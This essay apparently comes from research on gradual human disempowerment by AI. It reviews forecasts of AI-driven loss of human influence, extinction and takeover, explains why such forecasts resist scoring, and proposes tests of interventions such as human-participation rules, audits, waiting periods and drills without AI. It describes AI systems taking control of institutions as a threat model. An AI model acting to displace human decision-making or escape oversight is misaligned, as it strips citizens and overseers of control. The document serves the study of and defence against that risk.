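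The Forecasting Research Institute runs *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which puts new questions every month to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The panel's question closest to human influence is how many of the world's ten largest economies will count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. China and Russia are the only two now. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert in May and June 2026 expected the number to stay about the same until 2040. The median expert also gave a roughly 25% chance of at least four authoritarian states among the ten if AI came to match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The number of authoritarian states is only a partial measure of people's influence, because an authoritarian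 government may still depend on its people, and a government may stop depending on its people while remaining democratic.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked a more direct question, whether AI would cause "administrative disempowerment" by 2030. The term covers AI systems shutting enough people in any one country out of ordinary life, for instance by keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or at least 1% of the population from accessing their money for a year. Eight superforecasters gave this an average chance of 16% in 2023. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* showed 7.9% from 16 forecasters, and Manifold's version of the same question showed 34% with very little trading. The Metaculus and Manifold figures are undated snapshots, and all three estimates come from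 too few people to be reliable.

The criteria are also easier to meet than the name suggests. According to Manifold's page, British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 over possible financial crime, roughly one for every 80 residents. If AI fraud filters did the same and the freezes lasted a year, the question could resolve yes even though people had chosen the filters and could switch them off.

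Some researchers have given much higher figures for the worst outcomes. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Critch put the chance of human extinction through gradually ceded control at 50%. Duvenaud told Wiblin in August 2025 that he saw a 70–80% chance that almost everything he values would be gone by 2100. That figure includes sudden takeovers as well as gradual disempowerment. He would lower it to 5–10% if he thought it good for competition to replace humanity with other beings. Two people who expect the same events could therefore give estimates 60 percentage points or more apart because their values differ.

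### Forecasts of jobs, capability and welfare

Other forecasts have better samples but are about other questions. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked how fast AI would progress by 2030, and what would happen to the American economy at each speed. On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance.

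The panel's later surveys cover capability and welfare, and are reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* concerns extinction.

| Outcome | Who answered, and when | Median forecast |
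|---|---|---|
| Share of US adults in the labour force in 2050, if AI progress is rapid | Economists, October 2025 to February 2026 | 55%, down from 62% |
| Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists | Experts, April to May 2026 | 80% chance, most likely around 2050 |
| An AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity by 2100, if AI progress is rapid | Experts, May to June 2026 | 10% chance |
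| US life expectancy in 2100, if AI progress is rapid | Experts, June to July 2026 | 95 years, up from 79 |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 44 Metaculus forecasters, undated | 1% chance |

All of these except the two disasters could happen whether people kept or lost their influence. Relative disempowerment might bring longer lives and greater wealth. The Metaculus median also doesn't show how sharply forecasters disagreed. The mean of the same forecasts was 19%, so some forecasters must have given very high figures.

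Karger and colleagues found that experts' forecasts of the long-run economy differed mainly because they disagreed about the effects of highly capable AI, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would therefore not settle the economic questions. Human influence depends on politics as well as economics, so experts probably disagree about it even more.

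The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that the panel's experts and superforecasters also tended to expect gains on AI benchmarks too late. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours. Forecasts of lost human influence may not share this bias, because institutions can adopt AI much more slowly than it improves.

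### Why no one can score the central forecast

Researchers judge how far to trust a forecaster by comparing many forecasts with what happened. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event occurs and 0.09 if it doesn't. The score can't be calculated unless people agree on whether the event occurred.

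Irreversibility takes especially long to confirm. Suppose societies that have lost influence but can still regain it have a 5% chance of doing so each year. After 20 years, 36% of them will not yet have recovered, and an observer could easily mistake them for permanent cases. It takes about 58 years for that share to fall to 5%. Scoring forecasts earlier can reward the wrong conclusion. A forecast that Hungarian voters would not remove Orbán by the end of 2025 would have scored well, but they removed him four months later.

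*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 study in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. The study asked about existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Critics objected that this definition left out a future in which AI took control of nearly everything while the economy boomed and people lived on. The researchers had wanted to include an unrecoverable dystopia, but they could not find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether one had occurred.

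Extinction is easier to define, but forecasts of it, such as Critch's 50% estimate, are no easier to score, because no human would be left to record an extinction.

### Questions with earlier answers

Forecasters can instead predict a proxy for influence that will have a clear outcome within a few years. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares predictions about political events by experts, Metaculus users and AI systems. A good record on such questions shows skill at forecasting politics, but it doesn't show that the events lead towards a lasting loss of influence.

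A precise proxy can still fail to measure what it was meant to measure. The panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

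Where no statistic exists, forecasters can predict what a panel will later conclude, as they did for artificial general intelligence. This gives their forecasts something to be scored against, but it changes the question. Someone might see a 60% chance that people will have lost most of their influence over government by 2040, but only a 20% chance that most of a panel will say so. The two questions are easy to confuse, and the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its own account of a question framed this way, according to the discussion below its *Introducing LEAP*. If people had lost influence, panel members might also rely on AI advisers to tell them whether this had happened.

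Forecasts can also depend on a policy. Karger and colleagues asked how each of six policies would change economic growth and labour force participation. Forecasters could similarly estimate the chance that citizens will still be able to overturn an AI system's decision about their benefits in 2035, with and without a law that keeps trained officials in every benefits office. Only one of those two forecasts can be checked against an outcome, because the country will either pass the law or not.

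The two conditional forecasts can also make a good policy look harmful. Suppose a country passes the law only if the danger is already high, and the law then cuts the chance of losing this power from 40% to 30%. If the danger is low, the country doesn't pass the law, and the chance is 10%. An accurate forecaster would give 30% with the law and 10% without it. Asking directly for the law's effect, as Karger and colleagues did, avoids this confusion, but no single outcome can confirm the answer.

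### Chains of early events

An early event can raise or lower the estimated chance of a later one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that by 2030 some government will be unable to take back a major service from AI. The forecaster puts the chance of a lasting loss of influence by 2100 at 30% if that happens and 5% if it doesn't. The overall chance is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%, and in 2030 it should move to either 30% or 5%. Researchers could score the 20% estimate then, but they would have to wait until at least 2100 to score the 30% and 5% estimates, which are the reason to monitor the event.

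McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people to find such events and turned their answers into 75 questions. They then ranked some of them by value of information, which is high if an event is reasonably likely and would change people's forecasts a lot. Among events that could occur by 2030, administrative disempowerment ranked first for both the superforecasters and a group of experts who were more worried about AI. If it happened, the superforecasters would on average multiply their estimate of the risk of human extinction by about 13, and the experts by 1.9. Neither figure applies to the risk of humans losing influence.

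The superforecasters' averages also couldn't all be the views of one consistent forecaster. Someone who gives an event a 16% chance can believe it multiplies the risk of extinction by at most 1/0.16, or about 6, even if they think extinction never happens without it. For the multiplier to average 13, at least one respondent must have thought the event much less likely and far more alarming. McCaslin and colleagues confirm that one respondent's strong opinion raised the question's score. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the extinction question and four early events to anyone, which could produce a larger sample.

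Market prices offer a faster check on whether an event is informative. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao et al., 2026) had eight language models propose early events for 293 questions on the betting site Polymarket, then measured how far the odds moved when each event's result became known. The best models only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times. Applying this method to human influence would require a market that could eventually pay out on whether a loss was permanent, so it would have the same scoring problem.

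### Back-tests on the past

Duvenaud described a way to score forecasts without waiting for the outcomes. He, Alec Radford and others are trying to train a language model only on text from before about 1930, then measure how much probability it gives to headlines from 1940. They could adjust their forecasting method until it did well, then use the same method with a current model to predict the headlines of 2035. Because the forecasts are free text, they also don't have to decide in advance which statistic will matter.

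Later knowledge can leak into a model's training text, for example through a modern introduction to a novel from the 1920s, and undermine back-tests, in which the model forecasts events that have already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, warns that back-tests are error-prone and that many researchers admit to such leaks. It therefore cautions against relying on back-tests to claim that AI has matched the best human forecasters. In Metaculus's live contests, professional forecasters were still ahead of individual AI systems.

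A back-test also contains fewer separate cases than it seems. Thousands of headlines from 1940 concern the same war, so a method could score well by getting one thing right. A more serious problem is that a back-test, like the models of political instability, can only draw on decades in which institutions still needed people.

### When an alarm justifies acting

When a danger is rare, most alarms are false even if the warning system is fairly accurate. This problem also affects warnings from time series. Suppose 5% of societies are near a threshold, and a warning system detects 80% of them but also goes off in 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 societies, it would go off in 40 of the 50 near the threshold and in 95 of the 950 safe ones. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, would be correct.

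The answer depends heavily on how likely the danger seemed beforehand.

| Chance before the test | Chance after an alarm | Chance if there is no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 67% | 5% |

For human influence, the starting chance has to come from forecasts that nobody can score, and the detection rate is also a guess.

A 30% chance of danger can be enough to justify action. Acting is worthwhile if the harm it causes is less than the probability of danger multiplied by the loss that acting would avoid. Suppose a lasting loss of influence would harm a society by 100 units, and a two-year halt to replacing officials with AI would harm it by 10 but avoid half of that loss if the threshold was near. The halt is then worthwhile if the probability that the threshold is near is above 20% (10/50). If an alarm raises that probability from 5% to 30%, the expected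 loss avoided by the halt rises from 2.5 units to about 15, which is more than the 10 units of harm it causes.

With these figures, the alarm matters only for measures that cost between about 1% and 30% of the loss they would avoid. Cheaper measures, such as keeping a few officials trained to do the work without AI, are worthwhile whether or not the alarm goes off, and more expensive ones aren't worthwhile in either case.

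Running a second test can be better than acting immediately. If it is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors, a second alarm raises the chance of danger to 77%, while a negative result lowers it to 9%, below the break-even point. Halting only after a second alarm, rather than after the first, raises the expected net benefit from about 5 units to 9, not counting the resources the test uses. But waiting is risky when a point of no return may be close. If it reduced the loss that a halt could avoid from 50 units to less than about 33, acting on the first alarm would be better.

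The expected loss from acting should include any danger that the action itself creates. If the government had to take emergency control of AI companies to enforce the halt, it might keep that power and leave citizens with less influence than before. Even a 5% chance of this causing the full 100-unit loss would add 5 units to the expected loss from the halt, bringing it to 15. That is more than the 14.8 units of expected loss the halt would avoid, so the alarm would no longer justify it.

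## Testing whether an intervention moves the threshold

A measure such as a halt to replacing officials is worthwhile only if it changes where a society is heading. It could slow the approach to a tipping point, restore influence that people have already lost, move the threshold, or make it easier to recover from a collapse. Each effect needs its own evidence, because a measure may have one without the others.

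### The four effects in the toy society

| Effect | Example in the toy equation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the approach | Pressure rises from 0.16 by 0.0005 a year instead of 0.001 | It reaches the tipping point of 0.25 after 180 years instead of 90 |
| Restore influence | A programme lifts influence from 0.05 to 0.25 while pressure stays at 0.16 | Influence is now above the point of no return (0.2) and climbs to 0.8 |
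| Shift the threshold | Renewal becomes a fifth stronger | The tipping point rises from 0.25 to 0.30 |
| Make return easier | People gain 0.005 of influence per unit of time, however little they have left | Influence recovers from 0.05 once pressure falls below 0.136, instead of 0.0475 |

The steady gain in the last row could come from a protected training school for officials. It barely changes the tipping point, which rises from 0.25 to 0.26, but it nearly triples the pressure at which a collapsed society can recover. An evaluator who only asked whether the school prevented collapses would conclude it was almost useless.

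Lowering the pressure helps much more before a collapse than after one. A cut from 0.24 to 0.16 beforehand halves the point of no return, from 0.4 to 0.2, and lets the society survive a shock three times as large. The tipping point stays at a pressure of 0.25, and the protection disappears if pressure climbs back. Once influence has fallen to 0.05, the same cut is too small to restore it. Acemoglu and colleagues derive a policy that combines two of the effects. A temporary ban on AI advice restores knowledge, and a later cap on the advice's accuracy keeps pressure down.

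Measuring the level of influence can't show whether a policy lowered the pressure or moved the tipping point. Influence of 0.7 could mean a pressure of 0.21 with ordinary renewal, or a pressure of 0.252 with renewal a fifth stronger. In the second case, society would collapse if it repealed whatever strengthened its renewal, because 0.252 is above the original tipping point.

### Human participation rules and agency audits

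Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. In the five-member committee, a rule that at most two members may be AI systems would preserve one all-human majority. The rule would block one route to the threshold by preventing AI systems from replacing more members, but it would not restore influence that people have already lost.

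One proposal would let the minimum number of humans vary by area, depending on what legitimacy and reversibility require there. The two can require different numbers. On a committee where removing an AI member takes four votes, three humans may be enough to protect ordinary votes, but protecting reversibility requires four. Nobody has counted the coalitions in a real ministry, so any minimum set for one would be a guess.

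Attendance records could show that an institution obeys such a rule. To show that the rule protects human influence, an evaluator would need cases in which the humans reject the AI's advice and the institution then carries out their decision.

Moon and Boudreaux also want researchers to test whether an AI system reduces the number of humans in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes or shapes the options people see. They suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat the make-up of coalitions as a dimension of AI risk, alongside reliability and security. The agency audits that RAND is developing would test for these effects. An audit doesn't itself change how much influence people have, so how useful it is depends on whether it predicts losses of influence and whether anyone acts on it. To check the predictions, auditors could rate 40 planned uses of AI as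 high or low risk, and evaluators could measure a year later how often valid objections still changed decisions in each. If people had lost no more influence in the high-risk group than in the low-risk group, the audit would have failed to predict losses.

HumanAgencyBench, by Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), covers part of this. It scores AI assistants on six dimensions of support for human agency, using language models to simulate users' requests and grade the replies. It doesn't assess the rules under which an assistant is used, so a ministry could deploy one that scores well on all six dimensions and still allow nobody to overrule it.

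RAND also recommends that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. Restoring it would require them to keep the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and means of deliberation. Of RAND's proposals, this is the most directly aimed at making a return to human decision-making easier.

### What happened when regulators asked pilots to fly by hand

Compulsory practice without AI slowed the loss of capability in the simulations in *The enrichment paradox*. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tried a milder version with real pilots in January 2013, when it issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to give them more opportunities to fly manually.

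Three years later, government auditors found that the FAA had not determined whether airlines had done so. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Only two of the nine airlines the auditors visited analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions.

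Pilots' own reports would not have filled the gap. The auditors cite a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Yet on a five-point scale where 4 was the FAA's standard, their average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for take-offs.

The evidence that practice matters is stronger than the evidence that the alert led to any practice. *Flying the Needles* tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach and found that long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. Whether pilots flew long-haul or short-haul predicted their accuracy better than any other factor in the study. Casner and colleagues tested only 16 pilots and found hand control mostly intact even when pilots rarely practised it. Neither study assigned practice at random, and long-haul pilots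 may differ from short-haul pilots in other ways.

In its later guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), the FAA asks airlines to encourage manual flying on ordinary flights, sometimes for the whole departure and arrival, when the captain judges it safe. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. It also warns that pilots know many standard manual exercises so well that the exercises may not measure their underlying skill. It therefore recommends adding unexpected ones, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out with little help from automation or controllers. The guidance is not binding, although separate rules require pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand in training. The recommendations in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's revised bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), are not binding either.

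Practice of manual flying on ordinary flights was still patchy twelve years after the first alert. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports on a survey of just over 20 airlines, 30% of which admitted to limited knowledge of their own pilots' manual proficiency. All the European airlines said they trained manual flying in simulators and on ordinary flights, but respondents also said many airlines discouraged or prohibited it on ordinary flights.

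We therefore don't know whether the guidance improved anyone's flying, mainly because nobody set up a comparison at the start. The FAA could have recorded autopilot use and scores on surprise exercises at every airline before issuing the alert, then asked a randomly chosen half of the airlines to start following the guidance a year after the rest. A government that wants officials to practise without AI could still make the same kind of comparison if it takes the first measurements before the rule begins.

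### Taxes, ownership and firewalls

Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI-generated revenue and restricting AI systems' ownership of assets. A tax on the use of AI would mainly delay reaching the threshold. If the cost of doing a job with AI halves every year, then with a 30% tax AI becomes cheaper than the worker about four and a half months later, whatever the worker earns. Comparing when firms replace workers in taxed and untaxed industries would show whether the tax delayed replacement.

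The revenue could have the opposite effect by making the government less dependent on its citizens. Evaluators would have to check whether the government becomes less responsive to ordinary citizens as the revenue grows. Researchers have tried to do this with oil revenue.

Restrictions on what AI systems can own are meant to stop them from building up resources they could use to gain more influence. But an AI system can run a company that a person owns on paper. The official figure for assets owned by AI would then be zero whether or not the law worked. A better test would take a random sample of companies run mainly by AI, have the human owners order the sale of an asset, and count how many orders the companies carried out within a month.

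*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo) proposes "firewalls" between parts of society, including limits on companies' political speech and on financial flows between sectors. These are among the few proposals for moving the threshold itself. Suppose people lose 1.1 points of political influence for each point of economic influence they lose, and one economic point for each political point. Any initial loss then grows without limit. If a firewall halves the first effect to 0.55, an initial economic loss of 10 points grows to about 22 and stops. Researchers can test for this by checking whether economic setbacks lead to political ones less often after the firewall than before.

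### A wait before AI helps to build its successor

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Dario Amodei, sets out five principles for legislation on the most advanced AI. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which the law would cover. One principle is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before companies may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could extend this period. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the time is meant for safety testing and better security, so protecting people's influence over society would be a side effect.

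In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimated that if the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide distributions. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it continued throughout. It has also postponed a training run by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, that gains only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

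In the toy society, this slows the approach and leaves the tipping point where it was. How much that helps depends on what institutions do with the time. If a country needed four years to train officials to take work back from AI, five months would cover about a tenth of that time. A wait that applies to every new model also slows the pace of change, which could matter more than the delay itself if institutions are only just keeping up.

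Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development immediately and then try to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Congressman Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. They disagree mainly about the danger of losing control of the AI systems themselves. None of them offers evidence on where a tipping point in human influence lies.

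Even compliance is hard to confirm from outside. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can see when training begins, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work exempt from the 14-day wait. Amodei also proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators could check when research teams first used a model, but they could not show that the wait had delayed the automation of office work by four months, because no one knows to within four months when it would otherwise have happened.

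### Experiments that could detect a shift

Governments usually introduce a rule in stages, so they can test its effect by randomly choosing which offices adopt it first. Suppose AI drafts every decision in 60 benefits offices, and a new rule requires staff to decide a fifth of cases without it. Thirty randomly chosen offices start this year, and the other thirty start next year. Evaluators submit 50 valid test objections to each office and count how many lead to a correction.

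If the true correction rates average around 70% and vary between offices with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 3 points, so a gain of 10 points would be clear. Because objections to the same office share its managers and habits, an analyst who treated the 3,000 objections as independent would calculate a standard error of 1.7 points and be much too confident.

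This would show that the rule raised people's influence over the offices, but not that it moved a threshold. To test that, evaluators have to vary the amount of delegation as well as the rule. Suppose several hundred offices hand AI a larger share of decisions for six months, with the share set at random, and are then free to choose their own share. The table gives invented figures for how many offices return to their earlier level of human decision-making within a year.

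| AI's share during the six months | No rule | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84% | 94% | 86% |
| 70% | 80% | 90% | 84% |
| 80% | 26% | 36% | 80% |
| 90% | 20% | 30% | 24% |

Rule A helps ten more offices in every hundred at each level, but the sharp drop still comes when offices hand over between 70% and 80% of their decisions. Rule B moves the drop to between 80% and 90%. An evaluation of offices at 70% would favour Rule A, although Rule B would protect far more of them if the share rose to 80%.

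Evaluators of programmes that restore influence need to keep measuring it after the funding ends. At a pressure of 0.16 in the toy society, a programme that lifts influence from 0.05 to 0.15 looks successful while it lasts, but influence then falls to zero because it never rose above the point of no return. Researchers could locate that point by giving different offices programmes of different sizes and tracking influence in each office for some years after the programmes end.

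Researchers can't randomly assign offices to conditions that affect a whole country, such as whether its government needs its citizens' taxes, so they have to compare countries or states. If influence falls from 80 to 70 in states that adopt a law and from 80 to 60 in states that don't, the law appears to have prevented a 10-point loss. That estimate assumes that the two groups would have followed the same path without the law, which is more believable if they did so for years before it. It also assumes that the law didn't affect the states without it. If companies moved their most heavily automated work across the border, the law could have left influence 5 points higher in the states that adopted it and 5 points lower in the others than it would otherwise have been, and the estimate would still be 10 points.

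Humanity as a whole has no comparison group, and survival alone is weak evidence that an intervention worked. Suppose someone thinks a policy is equally likely to be useless, leaving a 30% chance of collapse, or to halve that chance to 15%. If the society then survives, the probability that the policy works rises only from 50% to 55%. Most evidence has to come from smaller units, such as benefits offices, and those findings may not hold for a state.

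### Drills without AI

An organisation can test whether it could take work back from AI by working without AI for a while. Suppose a benefits agency normally settles 1,000 claims a day. On the first day without AI, its staff settle 400, and they improve by 60 a day as they remember procedures and reorganise. They reach 1,000 on the eleventh day, with a backlog of 3,300 claims. At another agency with the same workload, staff also settle 400 on the first day but never get beyond 700. Its backlog grows by at least 300 claims a day until it hires more people or turns the AI back on.

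A one-day drill would give both agencies the same result, so the drill has to last until output returns to normal or stops improving. The agency also has to repeat it, because the trend matters more than any single recovery time. If recovery takes 11 days this year, 16 next year and 30 the year after, it is becoming harder for the agency to go back to working without AI, even if it settles more claims than ever with AI switched on.

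The FAA's warning about familiar exercises applies here. An agency that knows the date could save up easy claims or bring back retired staff for the week, so outside evaluators should choose the date and keep the usual mix of cases. To protect claimants, the AI can keep processing claims without staff seeing its decisions. Any claimant who has waited more than, say, five days then receives the AI's decision, and each release counts as a failure of the drill.

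Drills also give staff practice, so they could be an intervention as well as a test. Evaluators could assign some branches to a drill every three months and others to a single drill after two years. If the first group recovered faster in the two-year drill, regular drills would have made return easier.

A successful drill proves that an agency can work without AI when its managers want it to, but not that anyone else could make it do so. A harder test would be for an elected council to order the drill against the managers' wishes. No drill can test citizens' bargaining power, because a government can't temporarily start needing its citizens again.

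### When the measure improves and influence doesn't

Flight-data monitoring is a safety measure, but it can discourage pilots from practising the manual flying that safety requires. Respondents to a survey described by Halldale said that pilots avoid flying by hand because the monitoring might flag their deviations. Suppose pilots fly 10% of approaches by hand and the system flags 5% of those, compared with 1% of automated approaches, for an overall rate of 1.4%. If pilots then fly only 2% of approaches by hand and become twice as likely to deviate when they do, the overall rate falls to about 1.2% even though their manual flying has got worse. Reporting hand-flown approaches separately would reveal the decline, and keeping the data from anyone who disciplines pilots would remove part of the reason to avoid practice.

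People also adapt to tests. A pilot authorised to carry out evaluations told the auditors that most pilots switch on the autopilot as soon as they can when someone is grading them. Officials could learn to recognise planted objections and treat them with special care. Evaluators can guard against this by keeping a second measure secret and changing it every year. If an agency's score rises by 20 points on the published measure and by 2 on the secret one, the agency has probably improved mainly at the published test.

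Sahoo raises a more fundamental objection to formal appeal channels. People see that the institution has registered their complaints and that auditors have apparently reviewed them, so they accept further delegation. They may not notice that the auditors are AI systems or that almost no complaint succeeds. Sahoo calls this legitimacy laundering. It could happen even if the channel works fairly well. Suppose AI decides 10,000 cases a year and gets 1,000 wrong, and a new appeal channel corrects 30% of the errors. If the channel reassures people enough for the agency to give AI another 10,000 cases, the number of wrong AI decisions that stand rises from 1,000 to 1,400. The channel would have to correct half of all errors to keep the number at 1,000.

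Researchers can test this prediction, which Sahoo so far supports only with argument. An agency could introduce the channel in randomly chosen offices and see whether those offices later delegate more than the rest. The number of appeals is as ambiguous as an override rate, so evaluators should also track the share of valid test objections that succeed.

Abolishing appeals would leave people worse off wherever appeals do correct mistakes. A law could instead tie delegation to how well appeals work. For example, AI could take on more cases only while at least 90% of valid test objections led to a correction, and if the rate fell below 80%, officials would have to take cases back until it recovered. Someone other than the agency or its AI would have to run the tests, and officials would have to show in drills that they could still handle the returned cases.
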